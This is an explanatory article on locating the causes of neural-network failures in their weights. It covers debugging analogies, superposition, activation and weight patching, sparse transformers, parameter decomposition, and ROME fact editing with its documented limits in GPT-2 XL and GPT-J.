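# Finding the cause of a neural network's failure in its weights, and why this becomes infeasible in large models

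## What it would mean to find the cause of a network's failure

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that no person chose. Programmers write the network's structure and a training procedure, which adjusts these numbers, called parameters or weights, until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are close to the desired ones. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have billions of weights. Their failures include stating false facts, getting sums wrong and producing harmful text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the causes inside the network by working out what its weights compute. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a programmer turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The comparison sets a high standard,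 because a programmer who has the source code can usually say exactly why a program went wrong.

### Debugging a program and debugging a network

Suppose a shop's checkout program charges too much for some baskets. An engineer reproduces the failure and finds that it occurs only when a basket has exactly ten items. She checks that the stored prices are right and traces the error to the function that applies a bulk discount. One line of that function tests for "more than ten" items, but the shop's rule is "ten or more". She changes the line, runs the failing case again, and reruns the program's other tests to check that nothing else has broken.

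Reproducing a failure works fairly well with a trained network. The weights no longer change, so the same input gives the same output scores, apart from small numerical differences. A chatbot usually draws each word at random according to those scores, so the failure may appear in three runs out of ten, and the engineer then works with a failure rate. It is harder to reproduce how the fault arose. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) note in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* that training the same network again can give different results.

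The engineer can also narrow down a network's failure by shortening the prompt and swapping words until the failure depends on a single phrase. But this search can't lead to a faulty line of code, because the code that runs a language model consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and the same lines execute whether the answer is right or wrong. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), an overview from a software-engineering laboratory, makes the same contrast between a conventional program, which a debugger can stop at the failing line, and a network, where the cause of misbehaviour is spread across the weights.

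Anyone who has the file can overwrite a weight, but knowing which change to make is difficult. Rerunning the tests is also possible, but they provide weaker evidence because a language model has no complete specification to test against. *DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) points out that a wrong classification during training does not necessarily mean that the network has a bug, since no such network guarantees correct answers every time. Unlike a wrong total from the checkout program, which proves that the program has a bug, a wrong answer from a network may only reflect the error rate of a network that works as well as its training allows.

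### What happens inside a language model

A network's weights are arranged in layers. A neuron in a layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple activation function, such as the common ReLU function, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. During training, a loss function measures how far the output is from the expected output. Backpropagation uses calculus to find how the loss depends on each weight, and the training program shifts every weight slightly to reduce the loss.

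Current language models are mostly transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give the example of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta that needs four tokens for the word "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and refines that vector layer by layer. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block. The attention block moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so that the vector at "is in" can take up something from "Colosseum"; it consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) is a small network of neurons that processes each position separately. Both blocks add their results to the vector that was already there, and researchers call this running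 sum the residual stream:

state after a layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The program turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can estimate how much a head or neuron added to the logit of "Rome". The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

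A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They vary with the input, while the weights stay the same. Many interpretability experiments observe or manipulate activations, so using them to support a claim about weights requires a further argument or experiment.

Training usually proceeds in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and the training program changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. All these stages can alter the same weights, and the finished weight file contains no record of which stage or example gave a weight its value.

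### Three levels at which a cause can lie

A root cause here means the factor whose correction removes a failure for the right reason and leaves other behaviour intact. That factor can lie in the code that trains or serves the model. For example, if a server cuts off the end of long prompts, the model will give bad answers even though its weights are good, and correcting the server solves the problem. The factor can also lie in the training data or the reward signal, as when the examples contain a systematic mistake. Or the investigator can ask which of the learned weights produce the wrong answer, and how they do so.

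An engineer can know the cause at one of these levels but not at another. Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, interviewed four researchers about how they debug. One had a model that was especially poor at identifying names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnicity. The researcher found additional datasets rich in such names and retrained the model. This was a sensible diagnosis at the level of data, but it didn't identify which weights had handled those names badly. An investigator can also find weights that carry a behaviour without knowing which training examples shaped them.

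Software engineers have built tools that find faults in training code, though these tools are less general than they can seem. One example is DeepLocalize, which Wardat and colleagues introduce with a question from the programming forum Stack Overflow about why a small network had low accuracy. The network used mean squared error as its loss function, although its classification task called for categorical cross-entropy, and two of its layers lacked activation functions. DeepLocalize records the values that pass between layers during training, together with the weights and their updates. It raises an alarm when a value becomes infinite or undefined, when a layer's average stays at zero too often or stops changing, or when the network stops improving. Within seconds, it flagged the backward pass through the second layer, which suggested that the loss function was at fault.

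Wardat and colleagues tried the tool on 40 faulty models from Stack Overflow and GitHub, most of them with fewer than half a million weights. It detected a fault in 34 and located the fault correctly in 21. The built-in checks of Keras, a widely used programming library, together detected 32 and located none. In one of the models the tool missed, a developer had put a ReLU function in the last layer, although the network needed to output negative numbers. The network gave zero for all of them. The tool reported nothing because no value overflowed and nothing got stuck, but a person who looked at the last layer could explain the wrong outputs completely.

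Kim and colleagues later compared five tools of this kind. The best identified on average only 31% of the faults in the reference fixes. This rose to 61% when the researchers also accepted alternative fixes that worked as well or better, so even here the cause of a failure depends partly on which correction one has in mind. GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, reached 91% when they gave it the faulty program. But the faults on their list, such as a wrong learning rate, a missing layer or badly prepared data, come from choices that a developer made and can revise. Such tools help explain why a network fails to learn. When a model trains without trouble and then gives one wrong answer, its training record does little to explain the error.

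### Three tests for a cause in the weights

In the checkout program, the engineer could point to a single line of code, explain why it produced the wrong total, and correct it. With a network, someone may be able to do one of these things without the others, so it is worth testing for each separately.

Localising a failure means identifying a set of weights responsible for it that is small enough to be informative. Looking only at activations can lead an engineer to the wrong weights. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Weight Patching* that a component can look decisive in the activations because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier layers, even though the ability in question resides mainly in the weights of those earlier layers.

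To explain a failure is to say what the weights compute, and why that computation goes wrong on this input when it succeeds on others. The standard of proof is less obvious for explanation than for localisation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful six-level scale for claims about a feature, meaning a property of the input such as "is written in French". The lowest level is the claim that some information about the feature is present in the activations. A level near the top is the claim that an intervention on the feature changes behaviour through the proposed pathway. The most demanding claim is that the account correctly predicts the network's internal behaviour and outputs in altered cases it was not fitted to. An explanation of a failure ought to meet this standard, because it is easy to invent a plausible story about one wrong answer.

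Repair means changing the identified weights so that the failure disappears on new inputs without side effects. Testing on new inputs is necessary because the edited model may have simply memorised the failing prompt. Testing for side effects is necessary because weights are shared, so correcting one mistake may introduce others. Retraining on better data often repairs a failure without explaining it. Locating a failure may also not lead to a repair, as *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) documents for errors in mathematics.

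### Superposition, ablation, patching and steering

Weights are shared mainly because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions to keep apart. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one number. For illustration, say the number is +1 when the text is in French, −1 when it mentions a dog, and 0 when neither holds. If each feature is present in one text out of a hundred, independently of the other, a simple readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly. In one text out of ten thousand, both are present, so the two values cancel and the readout treats both as absent. This error comes from storing both features in one number, not from any single mistaken weight. An engineer who deleted the number to remove the dog feature would also lose the French feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition*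 that small networks learn such arrangements in training, including one that packs five features into two dimensions as a pentagon. They cautioned that it was unclear how much of this would generalise to real networks.

Ablation means removing a component, such as an attention head, and running the model again to see what changes. The experimenter removes a head by overwriting its output with zeros or with its average value. For example, a competent model completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads help to move the name into the answer, but removing them hurts performance less than one would expect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup heads that do little in normal operation and take over when the usual ones are missing. They cite a figure from *The Hydra Effect*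 (2023), a study of this self-repair, in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. A small effect under ablation is therefore poor evidence that a component is unimportant. Zeroing also removes everything the component carries, and zero may be a value that the later layers rarely received in training.

Patching is more selective, because it replaces an activation with one from another run. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, the experimenter runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with its saved counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to produce the other city in this context. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of copying matters. Copying from a run that works into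 one that fails tests what is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests what is necessary to maintain it. For example, if a behaviour needs two components at once, breaking either one stops it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

The same idea applies to weights. Sun and colleagues take a base model and a version of it that has had further training, keep the input fixed, and copy the weights of a single head or neuron from the trained version into the base model. They then measure the share of the internal difference between the two models that the copy restores. This comes closer to localisation in the sense of the test above, but it requires a suitable pair of models. Testing every neuron exactly would also take too much computation, so they screen neurons with an approximation.

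Steering adds a direction to the activations, or subtracts it, while the model runs. To find a direction for following instructions, Sun and colleagues take the activations at a chosen layer and position for prompts that contain an instruction, subtract those for the same prompts without it, and average the differences. Adding the resulting vector to the residual stream can push the model towards following the instruction even when the prompt omits it. Steering does not change the weights, so an unwanted behaviour it suppresses can return as soon as the steering stops. A change in behaviour also does not by itself show how the model normally produces that behaviour. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues that a patch to part of the activations can work by activating a dormant pathway, without changing the one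 that normally carries the feature.

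## Small networks whose errors can be read from the weights

The simplest transformer that can use context has a single attention layer and no MLP blocks. Elhage and colleagues found a type of mistake in such models that they could trace to its cause about as precisely as the engineer traced the wrong discount in the checkout program.

### Two tables for each attention head

An attention head performs two separate operations. It sets how much the current position takes from itself and each earlier position, and it determines what an attended token contributes. To set the amounts, the head multiplies the vector at the current position by one weight matrix to get a query, and the vectors at the available positions by another to get keys. The dot product of the query and a key is a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one.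 To determine the contribution, two further matrices turn the attended token's vector into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream.

In a one-layer model, the vectors that enter the head depend only on the tokens themselves, apart from information about position. Elhage and colleagues could therefore multiply the matrices together in advance, all the way from tokens to logits. With W_E for the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and W_U for the unembedding matrix, each head reduces to two large tables:

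table of attention scores = W_Eᵀ · W_QK · W_E

table of output effects = W_U · W_OV · W_E

The table of attention scores has an entry for every pairing of a current token with an earlier one. The table of output effects lists how much each token, if attended to, would raise or lower the logit of each possible next token. The model adds the contributions of all its heads to that of a direct path, W_U · W_E, which bypasses attention. The direct path can only express which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

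Each head therefore works on triples of an earlier token, the current token and the next one. Elhage and colleagues call these skip-trigrams, because other tokens may come between the first and the second. A head that attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind" stores the skip-trigram "keep … in mind". Most of the heads they examined mainly copied, raising the probability of a token that had already appeared.

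### How "keep in mind" leads to "keep at mind"

Suppose that one head also stores "keep … at bay". For any triple, its contribution to the next token's logit is a product:

contribution = attention from current token to earlier token × effect of earlier token on next token

Elhage and colleagues write this as f(a,b,c) = f₁(a,b) · f₂(a,c), where a is "keep", b is "in" or "at", and c is "mind" or "bay". Neither factor contains both b and c, so the head can't represent that "mind" belongs with "in" and "bay" with "at". If it raises the probability of both correct phrases, it must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

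The following numbers are invented. Let "keep" have an effect of 4 on "mind" and 3 on "bay", whatever the current token is.

| Text so far | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| keep … at | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

After "at", the head favours the wrong word. An engineer might lower the effect on "mind" from 4 to 2. The head would then favour "bay" after "at", by 1.2 to 0.8, but also after "in", by 1.5 to 1.0. No other values would work, because the effect on "mind" would have to be larger than the effect on "bay" to correct the output after "in", and smaller to correct it after "at". Changing the attention weights doesn't help either, because they are positive and scale both effects equally.

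A repair has to come from elsewhere in the model. The direct path could raise "bay" after "at", but it would do so in every text, including those without "keep". A second head would solve the problem properly. One head could attend from "in" to "keep" and raise "mind", while the other attended from "at" to "keep" and raised "bay". The table that a single head can produce for "keep" has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of the same row, whereas the correct table has rank two.

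This is a complete explanation of an error in terms of weights. It identifies the entries responsible, predicts which other phrases the model will mix up, and shows why the obvious correction fails. Elhage and colleagues often found such mixtures in the tables. They thought the arrangement was probably a net benefit to the model. That makes "bug" a slightly odd word for it, because this head, unlike the engineer's faulty discount line, may be doing as well as one head can. They did not measure how much the mixtures reduced accuracy.

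Even this model is too large to take in as a whole. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one table of output effects has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding the model to understanding a large database, which a person can query without holding it all in their head. A person using the tables must also work out the attention weights for each text. Because these weights add up to one, another word in the sentence can draw attention away from "keep" and shrink everything that "keep" contributes.

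The tables are readable because their rows and columns both correspond to words. A second attention layer complicates this because its queries and keys depend on what the first layer added to the residual stream, so an attention score may reflect more than two tokens. MLP blocks are harder still to interpret, and Elhage and colleagues reported much less success with them. One obstacle is superposition, which leaves the weight between two neurons without a single meaning, as *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* explains. Researchers have since tried to avoid this problem by training networks with far fewer connections or by looking for better units of analysis than neurons in ordinary networks.

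### Training a network to be readable

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly all weights are nonzero, and each neuron connects to thousands of others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed most of these connections during training. Their models, built at OpenAI, resemble the company's early language model GPT-2 and learned to predict Python code. After each update, the training program kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. It began with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights it kept, usually over the first half of training. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

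To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A pruning program attached a switch to every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream). Switching a node off fixed it at its average activation. The program searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performed the task to a chosen standard. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense models with similar pretraining loss. Deleting only the circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged its performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

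The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

On a slightly harder task, the model failed in a way that the researchers had predicted from its circuit. The model has to end a Python list with "]", or with "]]" if the list contains another list. The circuit detects each opening bracket, and an attention head averages the detections over all the text so far. If a second head computes that the average is above a threshold, the model writes "]]".

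Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes two closing brackets when the average is above 0.15 and one when it is below. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens scores 0.2, so the model closes it correctly. If the list grows to 40 tokens with no more brackets, the score drops to 0.05 and the model writes only one closing bracket. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens scores 0.1, but an unmatched opening bracket in a comment just before it could raise the score to about 0.17 (two brackets in 12 tokens), and the model would write two closing brackets.

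Gao and colleagues found both errors in the real model. The errors on long lists also occurred in the full model before pruning, and they closely tracked the strength of the averaged signal. This is strong evidence for the explanation, which predicted failures on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. They may well count brackets in a similar way, although a different mechanism could produce the same error.

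Even a readable network takes a lot of work to interpret. Gao and colleagues picked tasks that looked simple, yet each circuit they interpreted by hand took about a researcher-day. The bracket circuit uses six channels, but 283 connections link them to the rest of the network, and components left out of the simplified account add another 1,217 connections. The researchers thought the circuit would be difficult to trace without knowing the task in advance. Someone investigating an unexpected failure often would not know the task. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

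Researchers also dispute whether the pruned circuits show what the full model does. A replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not match the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues had conceded that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which an irrelevant node's value should be replaceable by any value the node normally takes, not just its average. The objection is weaker for the bracket errors on long lists, because the researchers observed those errors in the unpruned model.

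Some individual weights in weight-sparse transformers seem to be readable without any pruning. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can each be explained on their own, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

Sparse models are easier to read, but Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and use than dense models of comparable ability. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up the blocks. The researchers conclude that training frontier models this way will be infeasible. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes that limit as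 still a challenge.

Gao and colleagues tried to extend the benefits of sparsity to dense models by training a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with layers that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. The same procedure had a weaker effect on a second task. Both experiments changed activations, so they don't show which of the dense model's weights are responsible for the behavior.

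### Splitting ordinary weights into simpler parts

Parameter decomposition leaves a trained network's weights unchanged and tries to write them as a sum of components, only a few of which matter on any one input. It assumes that the network uses only some of its mechanisms at a time, and that these need not coincide with neurons or attention heads. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the first version on toy networks. It largely recovered the known mechanisms, but it needed a lot of tuning and sometimes mixed mechanisms together. A successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), changed how the method estimates which components matter. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), whose four core contributors work at the interpretability company Goodfire, then applied a third version to a whole small language model.

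In this version each component is a rank-one matrix, like the table for "keep" above, and a weight matrix W is approximately a sum of them:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

A component measures how strongly its input matches the read direction V, and adds a corresponding amount of the write direction U to the output. There may be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows the method to separate features in superposition. The program finds the directions by minimising a weighted sum of five penalties:

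loss = β₁ · worst-case error + β₂ · random error + β₃ · importance + β₄ · frequency + β₅ · remainder

The importance penalty relies on a second network, which estimates a value g between 0 and 1 for every component and every token. The program pushes these values down so that few components count as important on any input. To check the estimates, it multiplies each component by a number between g and 1 and measures how much the model's output changes. A component with g = 1 must therefore stay intact, while one with g = 0 may be shrunk by any amount, even to zero. The program draws the multipliers at random for the random error, and searches for the combination that changes the output most for the worst-case error. The frequency penalty discourages components from combining several unrelated functions, and the remainder penalty limits how much of the original matrix the components leave out.

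Bushnaq and colleagues use an extreme example to explain why such demanding tests are needed. Someone could invent a separate component for every training example, give it the right output for that example, and declare all the other components unimportant. This lookup table would reproduce the model's answers perfectly but explain nothing. It fails once the supposedly unimportant components may be present in any combination, because they then interfere with one another.

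The model has four layers and 67 million weights. Earlier work had decomposed a single layer of GPT-2 small, which is a larger model. The main advance here was decomposing a complete language model, apart from its embedding and unembedding matrices. The program used about 10,000 of its 38,912 components, and an average of 205 were important at any one token.

The result is only a partial copy of the model. With every component at full strength, it predicts text about as well as the original did after 82% of its training computation. The figure drops to 27% when the program randomly weakens the unimportant components, and to 8–12% when it keeps only components above an importance cut-off. A longer search also finds combinations of changes that drastically alter the output, so some components that look unimportant matter when others change with them.

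This can mislead someone looking for the cause of an output. Bushnaq and colleagues examined how the model closes the bracket in "< u , v >". A lenient pruning method found a circuit of 14 components that predicted the right symbol but failed completely under adversarial changes to the components left out. The stricter method needed 162 components even for the related prediction of a closing bracket straight after "u". With four layers and a few hundred components to trace, the researchers could still follow much of the path by hand. Their diagrams show which components influence which others, but not the full computation involved.

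They also edited the model by finding a component that was active mainly on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and replacing its write direction with one that raises the logit of "o". The edited model then tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces. For comparison, the researchers used LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique, to train a small add-on to the same weight matrix to produce the same behaviour. With 10 training examples, the add-on disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but it disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the manual edit did. Bushnaq and colleagues call their example cherry-picked, because the model happened to have a few components devoted almost entirely to emoticons. The edit shows that rewriting one identified part of the weights can change a behaviour predictably, but it added a quirk to a working model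 and did not test whether the method can find and repair a fault.

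## Wrong facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

If a language model places the Space Needle in Chicago, an engineer would like to find where the model stores the city and overwrite it, like correcting a wrong price in a shop's database. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this, called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They worked on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and comes from the research group EleutherAI. Both are small by today's standards, but far larger than the networks that researchers have analyzed weight by weight.

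### Tracing a fact through the activations

To find where a model stores a fact, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of patching that needs three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model takes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and outputs "Seattle", while the experimenter saves the vector at every token and layer.

In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds strong random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The model can still process "is in downtown", but it loses much of the information about which building the sentence is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.

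The last run starts from the same noisy input, but the experimenter puts back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and lets the later layers continue from there. The measure of that vector's importance is the probability it restores:

effect = P(Seattle, noisy input with one vector restored) − P(Seattle, noisy input)

Repeating this for every token and layer produces a map of where the information matters.

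On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. Restoring vectors just before the answer also had large effects, as expected, but Meng and colleagues had not known about the earlier site.

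Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of the MLP and attention blocks separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Restoring any single block's output made almost no difference, so they had to restore ten neighbouring layers at once, and the evidence therefore pointed to a range of layers. They proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add its properties to the residual stream, and that attention heads later copy the relevant property to the end of the prompt.

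Individual facts don't always follow this pattern. When GPT-2 XL gave the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, its answer depended mainly on the token "Mitsubishi" and little on the vectors at "Electric".

### Writing a new fact into a weight matrix

Meng and colleagues then tested their proposal on the weights. An MLP block has two main weight matrices. The first, together with the activation function, turns the incoming vector into a list of neuron values. The second, W, turns that list into the block's output. Meng and colleagues treat the list as a key k and the output as a value v, so that W works like a lookup table in which Wk ≈ v for many pairs.

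To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key k\* for the subject and a value v\* for the new fact. It obtains the key by running the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averaging the neuron values at the name's last token. To find the value, an optimisation program searches for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when substituted at that point. The program also tries to keep the model's continuations of "The Space Needle is a" unchanged, so that the building doesn't turn into something else. ROME then changes the matrix:

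Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here Ŵ is the edited matrix, and v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the desired output and W's current output. The matrix C = KKᵀ summarises the keys K that occur in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, turns the edit away from directions common in ordinary keys. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, and a column times a row gives a matrix of rank one. The denominator scales the change so that Ŵk\* equals v\* exactly.

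The formula solves a least-squares problem. Meng and colleagues assume that W already fits the stored pairs as closely as possible, so WC = VKᵀ, where V holds the stored values. They look for the matrix Ŵ that fits the same pairs best while also satisfying Ŵk\* = v\*. The extra condition changes the equation to ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update. In general, the update changes every weight in the matrix a little, so it does not identify a few faulty ones.

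A two-dimensional example shows how the edit affects other facts. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that W returns every key unchanged. The edit should make the key (1, 0) produce the value (0, 1). Then Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The key (0.6, 0.8), which might belong to another Seattle landmark, produced (0.6, 0.8) before the edit and now produces (0, 1.4). Its dot product with the edited key is 0.6, so its value changes by 0.6Λ.

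The matrix C can protect such a key, but this has a drawback. Suppose the sample of ordinary text contains 100 keys at (0.6, 0.8) and one at (0.8, −0.6). The formula then gives the results in the last column.

| Key | Output before | After, C = identity | After, C from the uneven sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), related | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.59, 0.81) |
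| (0, 1), unrelated | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.74, 0.26) |

The edit now hardly affects the common key, but it damages the key (0, 1), which it previously left unchanged. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so they have more room to avoid this, but their keys also overlap. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) similarly attributes the unwanted effects of edits mainly to correlations between facts in a model's internal space.

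Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false statements, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". This is a demanding test because the model initially gives the false answer a low probability, but it differs from correcting a real mistake. After single edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the right answer was more probable than the inserted one in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning inserted the statements just as reliably but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 10.3%.

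ROME was much more precise than fine-tuning, but Meng and colleagues presented it as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to correct errors. It changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged.

### Does it help to know where the fact is?

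Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different tokens and layers of GPT-2 XL. Edits generalised best at the last subject token, around layer 18, close to the site the researchers had found by tracing. They took this as confirmation that the weights there store the facts. But both results were averages over many facts, and an engineer with one wrong fact would want to know where that fact is stored.

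Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, and then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in separate experiments. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

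rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Tracing results were a poor guide to where edits would work. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but edits at other layers could overwrite them.

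One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of relation when they scored paraphrases and similar subjects, and again with GPT-2 XL, another dataset and another method of localisation. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer from a noisy input. The last task closely resembles tracing, but even then tracing results explained only about 3% more of the variation.

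The residual stream may explain how an edit can work even when it is made in the wrong place. Every layer adds to the same running sum, so a large enough change in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. Similarly, a programmer could add a line at the end of the checkout program that replaces the total for one basket. The customer would pay the right price, but the faulty discount line would still be there.

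Causal tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model runs, and editing shows where a change to the weights has the desired effect. The answers can differ, so Hase and colleagues do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing helped to show that the last subject token is important, and ROME works better on average there than at other tokens. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact, in which case a trace would be a poor guide to choosing among them.

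However, if edits succeed at many layers, a successful edit is poor evidence that the original fact was stored in the weights it changed.

### When other facts depend on the edited one

If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British Prime Minister, the model should also change its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?". *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of such multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine two to four facts. GPT-J answered 40.5% of them correctly before editing. After ROME inserted the new facts, GPT-J recalled 88.3% of those facts when asked directly, but answered only 7.4% of the multi-hop questions correctly. It answered 19.9% correctly when the prompt led it to write out its intermediate steps.

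ROME's formula suggests one reason for the drop. One benchmark question asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. One edit makes James Watt the creator of WALL-E, and another moves the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The question never mentions the university, so the neuron values that ROME used as the key for the second edit may never occur. Writing out the steps puts the university's name into the text, which may be why it helps.

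Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested a wider range of consequences. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the brother should also have Prince as a sibling, and Prince's mother should stay the same. They counted only successful edits and questions whose original answers the model had known. The weight-editing methods averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. On logical consequences such as the brother's siblings, GPT-J edited with ROME scored 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Popular subjects are connected to more facts, so editing one requires more other facts to change.

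Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of GPT-2 after ROME edits. The model still gave the old answer in only 27% of them. In 42% it gave another wrong answer or unrelated text, and in the rest it avoided answering. The edits had disturbed related facts without making them consistent. Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing. On a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, this method scored 29 points higher than ROME on average.

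### Many edits and real mistakes

A company maintaining a model would need to correct more than one fact. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied ROME edits one after another to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Nearly every edit succeeded at first, but the models slowly lost earlier edits and facts similar to the edited ones, and got worse at four standard language tasks. Somewhere between roughly 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit would disable the model, so that it lost almost all the earlier edits and could no longer do the tasks. On average, these disabling edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal ones.

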